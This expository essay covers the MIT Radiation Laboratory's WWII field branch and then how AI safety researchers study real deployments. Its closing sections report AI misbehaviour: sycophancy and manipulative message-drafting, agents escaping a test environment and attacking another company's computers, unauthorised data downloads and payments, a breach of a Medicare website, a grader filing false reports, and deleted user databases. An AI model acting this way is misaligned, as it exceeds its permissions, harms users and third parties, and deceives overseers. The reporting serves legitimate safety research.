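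The details of this story do not fit Micro-H, the branch's beacon system for bombers, though some versions present it as the success that ended military doubts about that system. With Micro-H, a navigator in the aircraft used H2X to measure the distance to two beacons. The fighters had neither H2X nor a navigator to operate it. In the story, the people at the radar are on the ground, as they were with MEW and SCR-584. Most likely, somebody confused two of the branch's projects.

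Ground control of fighters is therefore the better label, though it is unclear from the story which radar the operators used. MEW could have brought the squadrons to the right area, and SCR-584 could have placed them more precisely. The pilots must still have found the tanks by eye once they were below the cloud. The count of six tanks may be too high, because a pilot flying low and fast in bad weather could easily mistake a damaged tank for a destroyed one.

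### The Ardennes

On 16 December 1944 the German army attacked through the Ardennes, in Belgium and Luxembourg, and pushed a deep bulge into the American line. Bad weather kept many aircraft on the ground, which helped the attack succeed at first. Radar could guide aircraft through cloud, but pilots still had to take off and land in the bad weather.

The radars had to be near the front to be useful, which now put them in danger. The German spearhead was at one point only 11 miles from an Oboe ground station. Crews had to pull back much of the tactical radar, but they lost little equipment, and sets not in immediate danger kept working. Once the armies had contained the attack, the crews moved the radars forward again.

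The pilots' worst difficulty was telling the two sides apart. Quesada reported that the Bulge had no clear landmarks, that its roads were packed with traffic, and that "we couldn't distinguish our vehicles from theirs". His command tried to track every flight it sent there. If a controller knew where an aircraft was, and army headquarters knew which roads its troops were using, the controller could stop the pilot from attacking an American column.

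The protection Quesada described came mainly from tracking the aircraft, and it was only as good as the army's information about its own positions. He believed it had saved American lives but said that nobody could measure how many. SCR-584 sets could occasionally detect vehicles, and the Joint Board mentions "a couple of occasions" when ground radar detected German ones, but an echo from a truck does not show which army owns it. Some accounts nevertheless say that the stations tracked both friendly and enemy vehicles through the confusion.

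The Joint Board reports that in December, aircraft controlled by a single radar of IX Tactical Air Command destroyed 161 German aircraft in air combat, probably destroyed 11 more and damaged 72. Such totals normally rest on the reports of pilots, who in a crowded fight may shoot at the same aircraft and each report a victory. The true number was therefore probably lower, but the figures still show that the station was very busy.

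### The claims of 1 January 1945

On New Year's Day about 800 German aircraft attacked Allied airfields in Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Anti-aircraft batteries using SCR-584 radar claimed to have shot down 394 of them in three hours.

That number is too high. Later counts from German records put the day's losses from all causes at about 300 aircraft, and the gunners claimed almost a third more than that. The total also includes aircraft that Allied fighters shot down and others that German guns hit by mistake, so the gunners' real share must have been well below 300. Several batteries could easily fire at one aircraft and each count it when it fell.

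German losses were still severe, and the guns clearly caused many of them. But here the SCR-584 was aiming guns, the job it was designed for in Massachusetts, so even an accurate count of the losses they caused would not show how useful it was for directing attacks.

### What reached Cambridge

Most of this adaptation took place in Britain and France, but some of it depended on the laboratory at home. Stever's talk to the staff in September 1943 is the clearest early example of someone bringing the idea back to the laboratory. He said that radar had served mainly for defence and that it was time to take the offensive. By his account, the laboratory added height finding after the talk.

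Stever did not name the American radar, but his description of a microwave set that gave good positions but no heights may well refer to MEW. The unsigned history of the Eighth's unit records that the MEW sets arrived in 1944 without height finding, and that the RAF supplied its own Type 13 radars to make up for this. Freienmuth also remembered British Type 13s as the height finders at the forward posts. If Stever meant MEW, then the laboratory did not simply build height finding into it, and perhaps he meant that planners decided to pair it with a separate height finder. The talk may have contributed to that decision, but the order of events alone cannot show that it did.

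The conversion of eight SCR-584s into ground stations for Oboe is easier to trace, because a problem in the field led to specific hardware from the home laboratory.

Offensive control made it more important for controllers to tell friendly fighter groups apart, because they could not give orders to a group without knowing which echo it was. On a crowded MEW screen, the groups looked much alike. By January 1945 the Radiation Laboratory had developed Rosebud, a small beacon for selected fighters, along with a matching antenna for MEW. When the controller asked, the group's leader switched on the beacon, and that group's echo grew larger on the screen.

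## How much did the field staff contribute, and how do we know?

The branch's staff repaired radars, trained crews and helped turn defensive sets into tools for directing attacks. Measuring how much this mattered would require knowing how the air forces would have fared without the staff, and nobody made that comparison. The evidence consists mainly of praise from commanders, a contrast with Germany, and histories by people close to the work.

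### Praise from commanders

In September 1944 General Spaatz wrote to General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, about the branch. According to Guerlac, Spaatz credited much of his success to the prompt use of the newest radar. He called the branch's technical help "one of the most important factors contributing to our success".

Spaatz had no need to mention a hundred civilians to his superior, so he probably meant the praise. But he could see only the combined results of the radars, the factories that made them, the crews, the Army's own mechanics and the branch, and he had no similar force working without the branch to compare with his own. OSRD paid for the branch's help, so he had little reason to ask what else the engineers could have been doing. He was also writing around the time that people in Cambridge began to talk of cutting the branch, and he may have wanted to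 prevent the cuts.

General Frederick Anderson, Spaatz's deputy for operations, wanted to send the branch to other theatres once the war in Europe was over, calling it "an excellent training ground for personnel who will go to other theaters". He would have given up nothing, since he would no longer need the branch himself, but the request does suggest that he valued the staff's experience as well as their repairs.

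Other praise was for the equipment. Quesada called MEW "the best offensive instrument in his possession". The laboratory in Cambridge had designed MEW, but the branch had helped to make it mobile, and Quesada could have made little use in Belgium of a radar fixed to a headland in Devon. The field staff therefore deserve some of the credit, though the Army might have managed the conversion later without them.

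General Orvil Anderson came closest to making a comparison when he said that within MEW's range "every one of my fighters is worth two outside its range". He gave no counts, and fighters within range were also nearer home, with more fuel and fresher pilots. Even an exact figure would not have shown how much the field engineers added to the radar's effect.

### Could anyone have measured it?

To measure the value of the branch's help, no commander would have left half of his radars in poor repair while crews' lives depended on them. In principle, though, the Eighth Air Force could have given that help to only half of its H2X aircraft and counted how many sets in each half still worked over the target. If the help raised the share from 60 to 80 per cent, the test would have needed about 80 flights in each half to meet the usual statistical standard (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80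 per cent chance of detecting the difference). The Eighth flew 191 H2X sorties in March 1944, so one month would have been enough.

The closest available figures are at best weak evidence of the field staff's contribution. Two of the four British sets on the Emden raid of September 1943 failed before the target, while 181 of those 191 H2X aircraft reached their target six months later. But by then the Eighth Air Force had switched to a different radar and begun to receive factory-built sets, and an aircraft could reach its target with a broken radar. Even a working radar did not guarantee a successful raid, since most H2X formations missed by miles.

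In another NDRC project, psychologists could measure their contribution because they tested gunners with and without a change to the controls. Baxter describes how they studied gunners on the B-29 bomber, who had to track an attacking fighter, keep adjusting a sight to its size, and fire. Many could not do all three at once and fired in a regular rhythm whether or not they were on target. After the psychologists changed the controls, gunners stayed on target about 25 per cent more of the time. The Army also tried an automatic trigger, which used twice as much ammunition but scored three times as many hits, or 50 per cent more per round. These trials used aerial targets, and Japan surrendered before anyone could test the trigger in combat.

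### The comparison with Germany

In April 1945, during his last weeks as director, Trump interviewed captured leaders of radar development at Telefunken, a German electronics firm (William Thomas, *Rational Action*, 2015). The Germans told him that firms like theirs had little close contact with academic scientists. They also said that their technical staff found it "virtually impossible" to follow a radar to the front, where they could have seen how it performed or helped to train its crews. Trump concluded that this had badly hurt Germany and helped explain why its radar had fallen so far behind after a strong start.

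The engineers had reason to blame the authorities for their failures, but they would have known whether they could visit the front, so they were probably right about that. Baxter's witness from a large German electrical firm made a similar complaint, but he may have been one of the same people, so his testimony may not be a second source.

Trump's explanation for the German lag is harder to accept. The radar historian Louis Brown judged Germany's early sets "generally about a year ahead of the Americans". The Allies' great advantage in microwaves came from the magnetron, which predated the Radiation Laboratory. Telefunken's engineers would not have learned how to build one by visiting batteries at the front.

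Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, gave other reasons for Germany's failure to produce very short-wave radar in time. In his foreword to the 1968 edition of Baxter's history, he wrote that German research was split between groups that "hated one another more than their common enemy", and that Hitler constantly interfered on intuition. Each man's explanation favoured his own organisation. Trump, who ran a field laboratory, blamed the lack of access to the field, while Bush, who had run an independent civilian agency, blamed rivalry and interference from above.

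The Germans also learned from combat to some extent. They spread their radar frequencies to escape jamming and set out decoys that looked like submarines on Allied screens. Information from the front must have reached German designers somehow, though perhaps more slowly than it reached Cambridge.

Britain fits Trump's argument better. In a London lecture in November 1945, the physicist Edward Appleton said that a commander-in-chief now had his own scientific adviser, and that a scientist would often join a bombing mission to study new weapons. But Britain also had the magnetron before anyone else and could draw on American factories. There are too few countries to compare, with too many differences between them, to tell how much scientists' access to the front mattered.

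A fairer comparison is between American scientists who visited Europe and those who went to the Pacific. According to Baxter, the London Mission introduced and guided visitors to Europe, but early visitors to the Pacific had no permanent OSRD group to help them. Some of these Pacific missions were very successful, while others "left a trail of misunderstanding and antagonism". Some travelling scientists also broke a rule against promoting unfinished weapons to field commanders, hoping the commanders would put pressure on officials at home. Baxter does not count the successes and failures, and the two theatres differed in many other ways. But the visitors came from the same country, and often from the same laboratories, so the contrast is reasonable evidence that scientists did better where a permanent group knew the local people.

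### Operations research and field laboratories

Thomas distinguishes two kinds of wartime field science that developed side by side. Operations research groups analysed statistics from many missions to find better ways of using forces and equipment. Field laboratories, such as the British Branch, installed and adapted new equipment. Baxter's description of the branch as a pool of people, equipment and know-how fits the second kind.

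Operations research also began with radar. Baxter traces it to 1940, when the British had trouble coordinating their new coastal radars with anti-aircraft guns and fighters. The physicist Patrick Blackett led a small group that studied how well the radar worked in operation. He believed numerical thinking could help commanders "avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". It soon became clear that a group like his should belong to the fighting service rather than to a development laboratory.

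In autumn 1941 two American researchers calculated that only about one depth-charge attack in twenty was likely to succeed, even with the best possible underwater detection. In March 1942, at the Navy's request, the NDRC set up a group similar to Blackett's to study anti-submarine tactics. By summer 1943 it had 44 men, including 18 physicists, 14 actuaries and an architect. They put reports of attacks and sightings on punched cards and analysed them by machine. One study led to a change in the depth at which aircraft bombs exploded, which doubled the bombs' effective lethal range without new hardware.

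The group's studies of radar are a good example of what statistics could find. In its final summary, ORG (1945), the group listed work on the "blip-scan ratio". This is the fraction of a radar's sweeps on which a target actually produces an echo. If the ratio is *b* and each sweep is independent, the chance of at least one echo in *n* sweeps is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

With a ratio of 0.3, a target has an 83 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five sweeps. With a ratio of 0.1, the chance is only 41 per cent. An analyst who found one squadron at 0.1 and the rest at 0.3 would know that something was wrong and roughly how many targets the squadron was missing. The squadron's crews might never suspect a problem, because they could not see the targets they missed.

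The statistics would not show the cause, though. An engineer at the airfield could open the set and find water in a waveguide, or watch the operator and see that he had misunderstood a control. But the engineer might repair every radar and never notice that the aircraft were searching the wrong patch of sea. He would also have trouble telling a common fault from a rare one if he saw only the sets people brought him.

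The two kinds of group could also act on their findings in different ways. Analysts worked for a commander, so they could recommend new tactics to him directly, but they had no workshop. The branch had workshops and, according to Baxter, a direct teletype link to Cambridge. It could modify a radar or ask the designers for new parts, as it did when it turned gun-aiming radars into ground stations for Oboe. It was less well placed to tell a general that his plan was wrong, and Bowles doubted that its staff understood such matters.

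In practice the groups overlapped. OSRD trained some of the Army Air Forces' analysts at the Radiation Laboratory, and the branch's engineers also worked on tactics. The Army nevertheless came to recognise different kinds of civilian. In August 1944 it replaced its manual on "technical observers and service specialists" with the War Department's *Regulations for Civilian Operations Analysts, Scientific Consultants, and Technical Observers* (1944).

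Baxter writes that field scientists also had to manage the forces' expectations. This work is difficult to measure too, because disappointments that were prevented can't be counted. If a new device arrived with poor instructions and failed on its first mission, a commander might reject it for good. A spectacular first success could also do harm. Azon, a bomb that an airman could steer left or right by radio, did so well against a viaduct at the Brenner Pass that a command might expect it to work against anything. Baxter warned that this kind of enthusiasm also led to failure, and sometimes to rejection. A scientist who knew the device's limits could help prevent both outcomes.

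### Who wrote the histories

Later accounts of the branch rely heavily on Guerlac's history. According to The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development*, he was an academic historian with a scientific background who had unusual access as a member of the laboratory. Plans to publish the history after the war fell through because some inventors feared for their patent rights. For four decades it existed only as loose pages in a few libraries, so most of the airmen and engineers it described had little chance to correct it.

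Trump's diary, in the *J. G. Trump papers, 1944-1945*, is closer to the events. From February 1944 to April 1945 he recorded in detail his discussions with American air commanders and British radar scientists. Unlike a letter of thanks, the diary could help a historian trace which request led to which modification, and how long each took. But it is still the director's own view of his organisation.

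### What the branch cost

In July 1944 the branch had 78 of the laboratory's people, about 7 per cent of the 1,189 scientists and engineers the laboratory employed when its staff peaked in August 1945. The comparison is rough because the two figures are thirteen months apart and the 78 probably included some secretaries and machinists.

In July 1944 the branch probably had between about 3 and 8 per cent of the laboratory's scientists. The share was about 8 per cent if all 78 people at the branch were scientists or engineers and the laboratory had a fifth fewer scientists than at its peak. It was about 3 per cent if only half of the 78 were scientists or engineers and the laboratory had already reached its full scientific strength.

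The financial cost is even less certain. ABL-15, the countermeasures laboratory next door, cost about $1 million and had up to 68 people. At the same cost per head, a staff of 99 would have cost about $1.5 million, or 1.4 per cent of MIT's OSRD contracts. This excludes the radars, which the forces would have needed anyway.

People were harder to replace than money. Time's *Yankee Scientist* (1944) described Bush's "tug of war with the Army" over young researchers, who were nearly the only people trained in the new electronics. That spring the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Compton protested to the War Department that morale had reached "an all-time low", and OSRD managed to keep the men. The laboratory was fighting to keep fifty people while it had more than fifty in Britain. Its leaders evidently thought the branch was worth the sacrifice, though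 they could not calculate what the same people would have achieved in Cambridge.

Before the branch existed, a service that needed a laboratory expert to set up new equipment often tried to recruit him permanently, preferably in uniform. Baxter estimates that the laboratory lost about 100 men this way in its first two years. By contrast, staff at the branch still belonged to the laboratory and could come back with what they had learned. If the branch prevented even some such permanent transfers, the laboratory's net loss of staff was smaller than the figure of 78 suggests.

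### The argument over early cuts

As the Allies advanced across France in 1944, people at the laboratory and OSRD began to think that the branch's work would soon be finished and that they should turn to the Pacific. Ridenour returned to Cambridge that autumn after advising the air forces in Europe. According to Guerlac, Ridenour strongly opposed the widespread view that support for the branch could be "considerably curtailed without injuring the war effort".

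Ridenour had recently seen the branch at work, and he could be critical of technical people. A large cut in the autumn of 1944 would also have been badly timed, because the war lasted longer than many had hoped. The Ardennes attack in December put heavy demands on the radars near the front, and the branch was still enlarging its Paris base early in 1945.

The people who wanted cuts may still have had a point. Unlike Spaatz, they knew what else the laboratory could do with its engineers. By then the air forces had taken over some of the branch's early work, such as maintaining Oboe, and factory-built H2X sets had replaced the handmade ones. The case for the branch was strongest when equipment was new, so it was reasonable to ask how many people the branch still needed.

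Trump left at the end of April 1945, and Germany surrendered in May. By then the London Mission had largely turned to scientific intelligence and was sending people to investigate German laboratories. OSRD ended most of the NDRC's contracts by 31 August, and the Radiation Laboratory closed in December.

### The Office of Field Service

Bush created the Office of Field Service on 15 October 1943 to send more scientists from OSRD's laboratories to the forces. He thought that, as the war went on, the forces probably needed scientists more to help them use existing equipment than to invent new weapons. Compton became the office's chief, with the physicist Alan Waterman as his deputy. The office opened only two weeks after the NDRC had approved the British Branch, so Bush cannot have based it on the branch's success. The office and the branch were both responses to the same demand, and by summer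 1943 OSRD was already supplying hundreds of consultants to the American and British forces.

Baxter quotes Bush's conditions for a successful posting. The officer receiving the scientists had to want them, let them see the information they needed, and give them reasonable freedom to work. In return, the scientists reported to the commander, who controlled who else could read their reports. The British Branch had more independence because its director answered to DuBridge.

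The scientists remained civilians so they could talk freely to both generals and privates. They wore Army uniforms with a "Scientific Consultant" patch and had officers' privileges, which tested their character. Baxter reports that a few "became more military than the military". The office could send people quickly. When the Navy asked for sixteen countermeasures specialists for the Normandy landings, they and their equipment were on their way within five days. But laboratories were often reluctant to release their best people.

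Officers wrote letters commending 42 of the office's men, or 12 per cent, which implies a total of about 350. The percentage is hard to interpret because a scientist might do excellent work for an officer who never wrote such letters, and Baxter gives no matching count of complaints. The fullest history, *Combat scientists* (Thiesmeyer and Burchard, 1947), has a similar weakness. Three of the four people credited in the book had helped to run the office: John Burchard, who had been its deputy chief; Waterman, who edited the volume; and Compton, who wrote the foreword.

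### Copies in the Pacific

The two laboratories at Malvern already did much of the office's job in Europe, so the office concentrated on the Pacific. Thomas argues that its ventures there were more like the British Branch than like operations research. Marshall's group of technical specialists in Hawaii is the clearest example.

In spring 1945 the office's leaders began planning a field laboratory for radar and countermeasures at Manila, modelled on the two in England. According to Baxter, the air forces' praise for those laboratories helped win support at home, so letters like Spaatz's had practical effects, however well or badly they measured the laboratories' contribution. Waterman left for Manila on 20 April to discuss the idea. The forces there also wanted help against suicide attacks and in finding enemy mortars and artillery, and the plan grew into a Pacific Branch covering most of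 OSRD's fields.

General MacArthur's headquarters approved the plan for a Pacific Branch, which was to have senior advisers, a pool of specialists for temporary jobs, and laboratories for emergency work. It could write to OSRD directly on technical matters, as the British Branch had done with Cambridge. But its director would report to MacArthur, who would control its priorities and the movement of its people. This would have tied the branch more closely to the commander's plans and given it somewhat less freedom.

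Compton arrived in Manila as director of the Pacific Branch on 5 August 1945. About 60 scientists were already working there, and OSRD had lined up about 200 more for the following months. Japan surrendered less than two weeks after he arrived, too soon to tell whether the arrangement worked as well under a commander's control.

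## How do AI safety researchers learn from real deployments today?

Compton went to Manila so that scientists could work where the forces used their equipment. Most AI safety researchers today never meet the people who use the systems they study. They learn about deployment mainly from records of conversations, reviews of failures and incidents that companies disclose.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. One of their main concerns is misalignment, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes as an AI model failing to follow instructions, or taking actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The systems include chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and agents, which can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending emails.

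### Why tests miss some failures

Before releasing a model, an AI company runs it on large sets of prepared prompts and scores the answers. People then use the model in ways that nobody prepared for, such as continuing a conversation for weeks, misreading an answer, or leaving an agent running while they do something else. Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

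Some failures are simply too rare for a test to find. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 10,000 and a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The formula for the chance of a radar echo in several sweeps works here too:

*P* = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The tester has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure even once, if the prompts resemble what real users type. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 such failures daily.

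### Studying conversations in bulk

A company that runs a chatbot has records of what its users type, but users may have typed it in confidence. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic described a tool that finds general patterns in conversations without showing the conversations to researchers. The company now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a tool for studying how people use Claude. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions about each one. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few users or conversations. The researcher receives only the descriptions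 and the counts.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this method on 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

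In some conversations Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before replying. A test that scored one reply at a time could easily have missed this, because a single suggested message may look harmless.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that relied on ratings might have mistaken them for good service.

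The method usually cannot show what users did after a conversation, which is a serious weakness. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. They did find some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The share of worrying conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend came from conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, and the kind of people who did so may have changed.

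OpenAI has taken a different approach to the same sort of data. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then to assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models.

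One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, lost the data and complained. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the complaint. The code might well have passed a test that ended when the model produced it.

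A search that starts from unhappy users will probably miss many users who are happy but being misled by the model, and Sharma and colleagues found that such users exist. Sheahan's judges noticed some problems that users had apparently missed, but only in conversations where something else had already upset the user.

Both methods also depend on how well an AI model can judge a conversation. Sheahan compared judges with human experts and found that newer models did better. But the test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, which makes a judge look more accurate than it would be in use. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. If half of the conversations contain a problem, 99 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one in 1,000 does, the figure is

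(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8 per cent.

More than 90% of the flags would then be false alarms, so someone would have to check them before drawing conclusions about a rare kind of harm.

### Watching agents at work

Agents leave another kind of record, because each use of a tool passes through the company's computers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their products.

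People let Claude Code do more as they got used to it. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users stepping in when something looked wrong instead of approving every action. That is plausible, but the logs record only the interruptions, not how closely users were watching the rest of the time.

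The study also shows how much test results can differ from ordinary use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR measured how long a person would need for a task, while the logs measured how long Claude ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

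Anthropic looked at 998,481 separate tool calls made through its API. Claude judged that 73 per cent had a human involved in some way and that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic could not link the calls into complete tasks or tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. It suspected that many of the riskiest actions were tests. A customer's staff might also have checked the agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see them.

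### What outsiders can study

All of these studies came from the companies that sell the models. In 2026 Anthropic tried involving outsiders: METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study, which the company ran on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A new Claude model was released during the period METR sampled, so METR could compare how people used Claude Code before and after the release.

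The outside researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of chats. They then received the group descriptions and counts from Claude users' conversations, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, safety or its confidential information, or to correct errors, but it agreed not to influence the researchers' conclusions. It withheld or edited descriptions that covered about 3 to 4 per cent of each group's conversations. It also published the exact results it gave the researchers, so others can check their reasoning but not the underlying conversations.

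The summaries can make things look worse than they are. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small. The instructions for describing groups also slightly favoured descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic removed all the answers to one question from the Oxford group because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading results. A researcher who could read even twenty of the original conversations would probably have spotted such a mistake quickly, but the privacy rules prevent this.

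Researchers don't need to go through the companies if users publish their own records. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions that software developers had posted in public repositories or agreed to share. Anyone can inspect the study's labels and reproduce its totals. But people who publish their sessions may differ from those who don't. For example, a bank's programmers are unlikely to post theirs.

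### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company came to release the update.

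During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals. In a simple version it would be

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … ,

where each *r* is a signal, such as whether an answer is correct, and each *w* is the weight it receives. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

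Before the release, the company's automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

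Despite this feeling, OpenAI released the update, which had done well on every measure, and later called the decision "the wrong call". None of its tests before release specifically measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and the fault was that its responses were geared too much toward being liked. The testers noticed something that the measurements did not cover, but their complaint was too vague to show what needed fixing.

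The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and users' comments that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some volunteers test certain models early and give direct feedback.

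This is good evidence that people who spend time with a model can notice a problem before the statistics show it. But it is one case, which OpenAI chose to explain after the failure had become public. The review does not say how many testers had doubts, or how often similar doubts about other updates had proved groundless.

Outsiders have also begun to review failures. In July 2026 several OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day. Outside investigators can question the company's account, but they still start from a failure that somebody has already noticed.

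### Disclosing incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. By 16 October 2026 it listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October, with most from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

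OpenAI often learned of these cases late. All four that it added to its list in mid-October happened in June, and it didn't know about three of them until August or September. The company had been searching back through billions of training and test runs, so the cluster in May and June may partly reflect where it looked. The list can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases the search missed.

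The automated graders were part of the problem. In the hospital case, the AI grader accepted some of the agent's answers and rejected others, but did not consistently flag how the agent had got them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that graders like this may have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat, because an agent that cheats unnoticed still gets its reward. In the 6 October case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload false reports of its findings. Sheahan's judges and Anthropic Insights also use AI models to assess other models' behaviour, so people need to check their results occasionally.

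Investigators could reconstruct some cases because the models had written out their reasoning. In both the hospital and wallet cases, this reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical. Such evidence may be getting weaker. According to Fortune (2026), in OpenAI's tests of its newer model Astra, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

Many of these cases occurred before deployment. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the six cases published in September involved unreleased models in training or testing. They affected real websites and organisations, but researchers can learn little from them about what happens when a customer uses a finished product.

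News reports fill some of that gap. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a released model that deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it is useful for flagging a problem but is weak evidence about its cause.

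### The Medicare breach

While researching medical spending, one of OpenAI's test agents also broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some data that was not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that the government released to parliament, which show how the time was spent.

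| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

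OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. It sent the report to a public tip-off address, where staff did not see it until the next day. The agency then needed several days to confirm the problem and pass the news upwards. Better detection at OpenAI would have saved the most time, but a named contact on each side could also have saved several days.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable". The government now plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

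The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the European Union's code for AI companies gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the problem, so the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach would not have counted. Even so, if the same rule had covered that breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it did.

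These reports go to officials, so most safety researchers would not see them. Some misbehaviour also falls outside the reporting categories. In September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. The agents had caused no obvious damage, so the European deadlines would probably not have applied. Outsiders could investigate only because the agents had posted on a public site.

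### A shop in the office

A company can also put a model to work on a small scale and watch what happens. In a spring 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

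The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and after one asked for a tungsten cube, Claude stocked metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, Claude announced that it would stop offering one, but it was offering discounts again within days.

The researchers worked in the same building as the customers, so they could ask them what they had been trying to do. They could also follow the same shop from day to day, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with single transcripts. But the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing its product, so they probably haggled far more than people in an ordinary office would. Researchers also cannot tell from one shop in one month how often a problem would occur elsewhere.

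### Who works beside the users?

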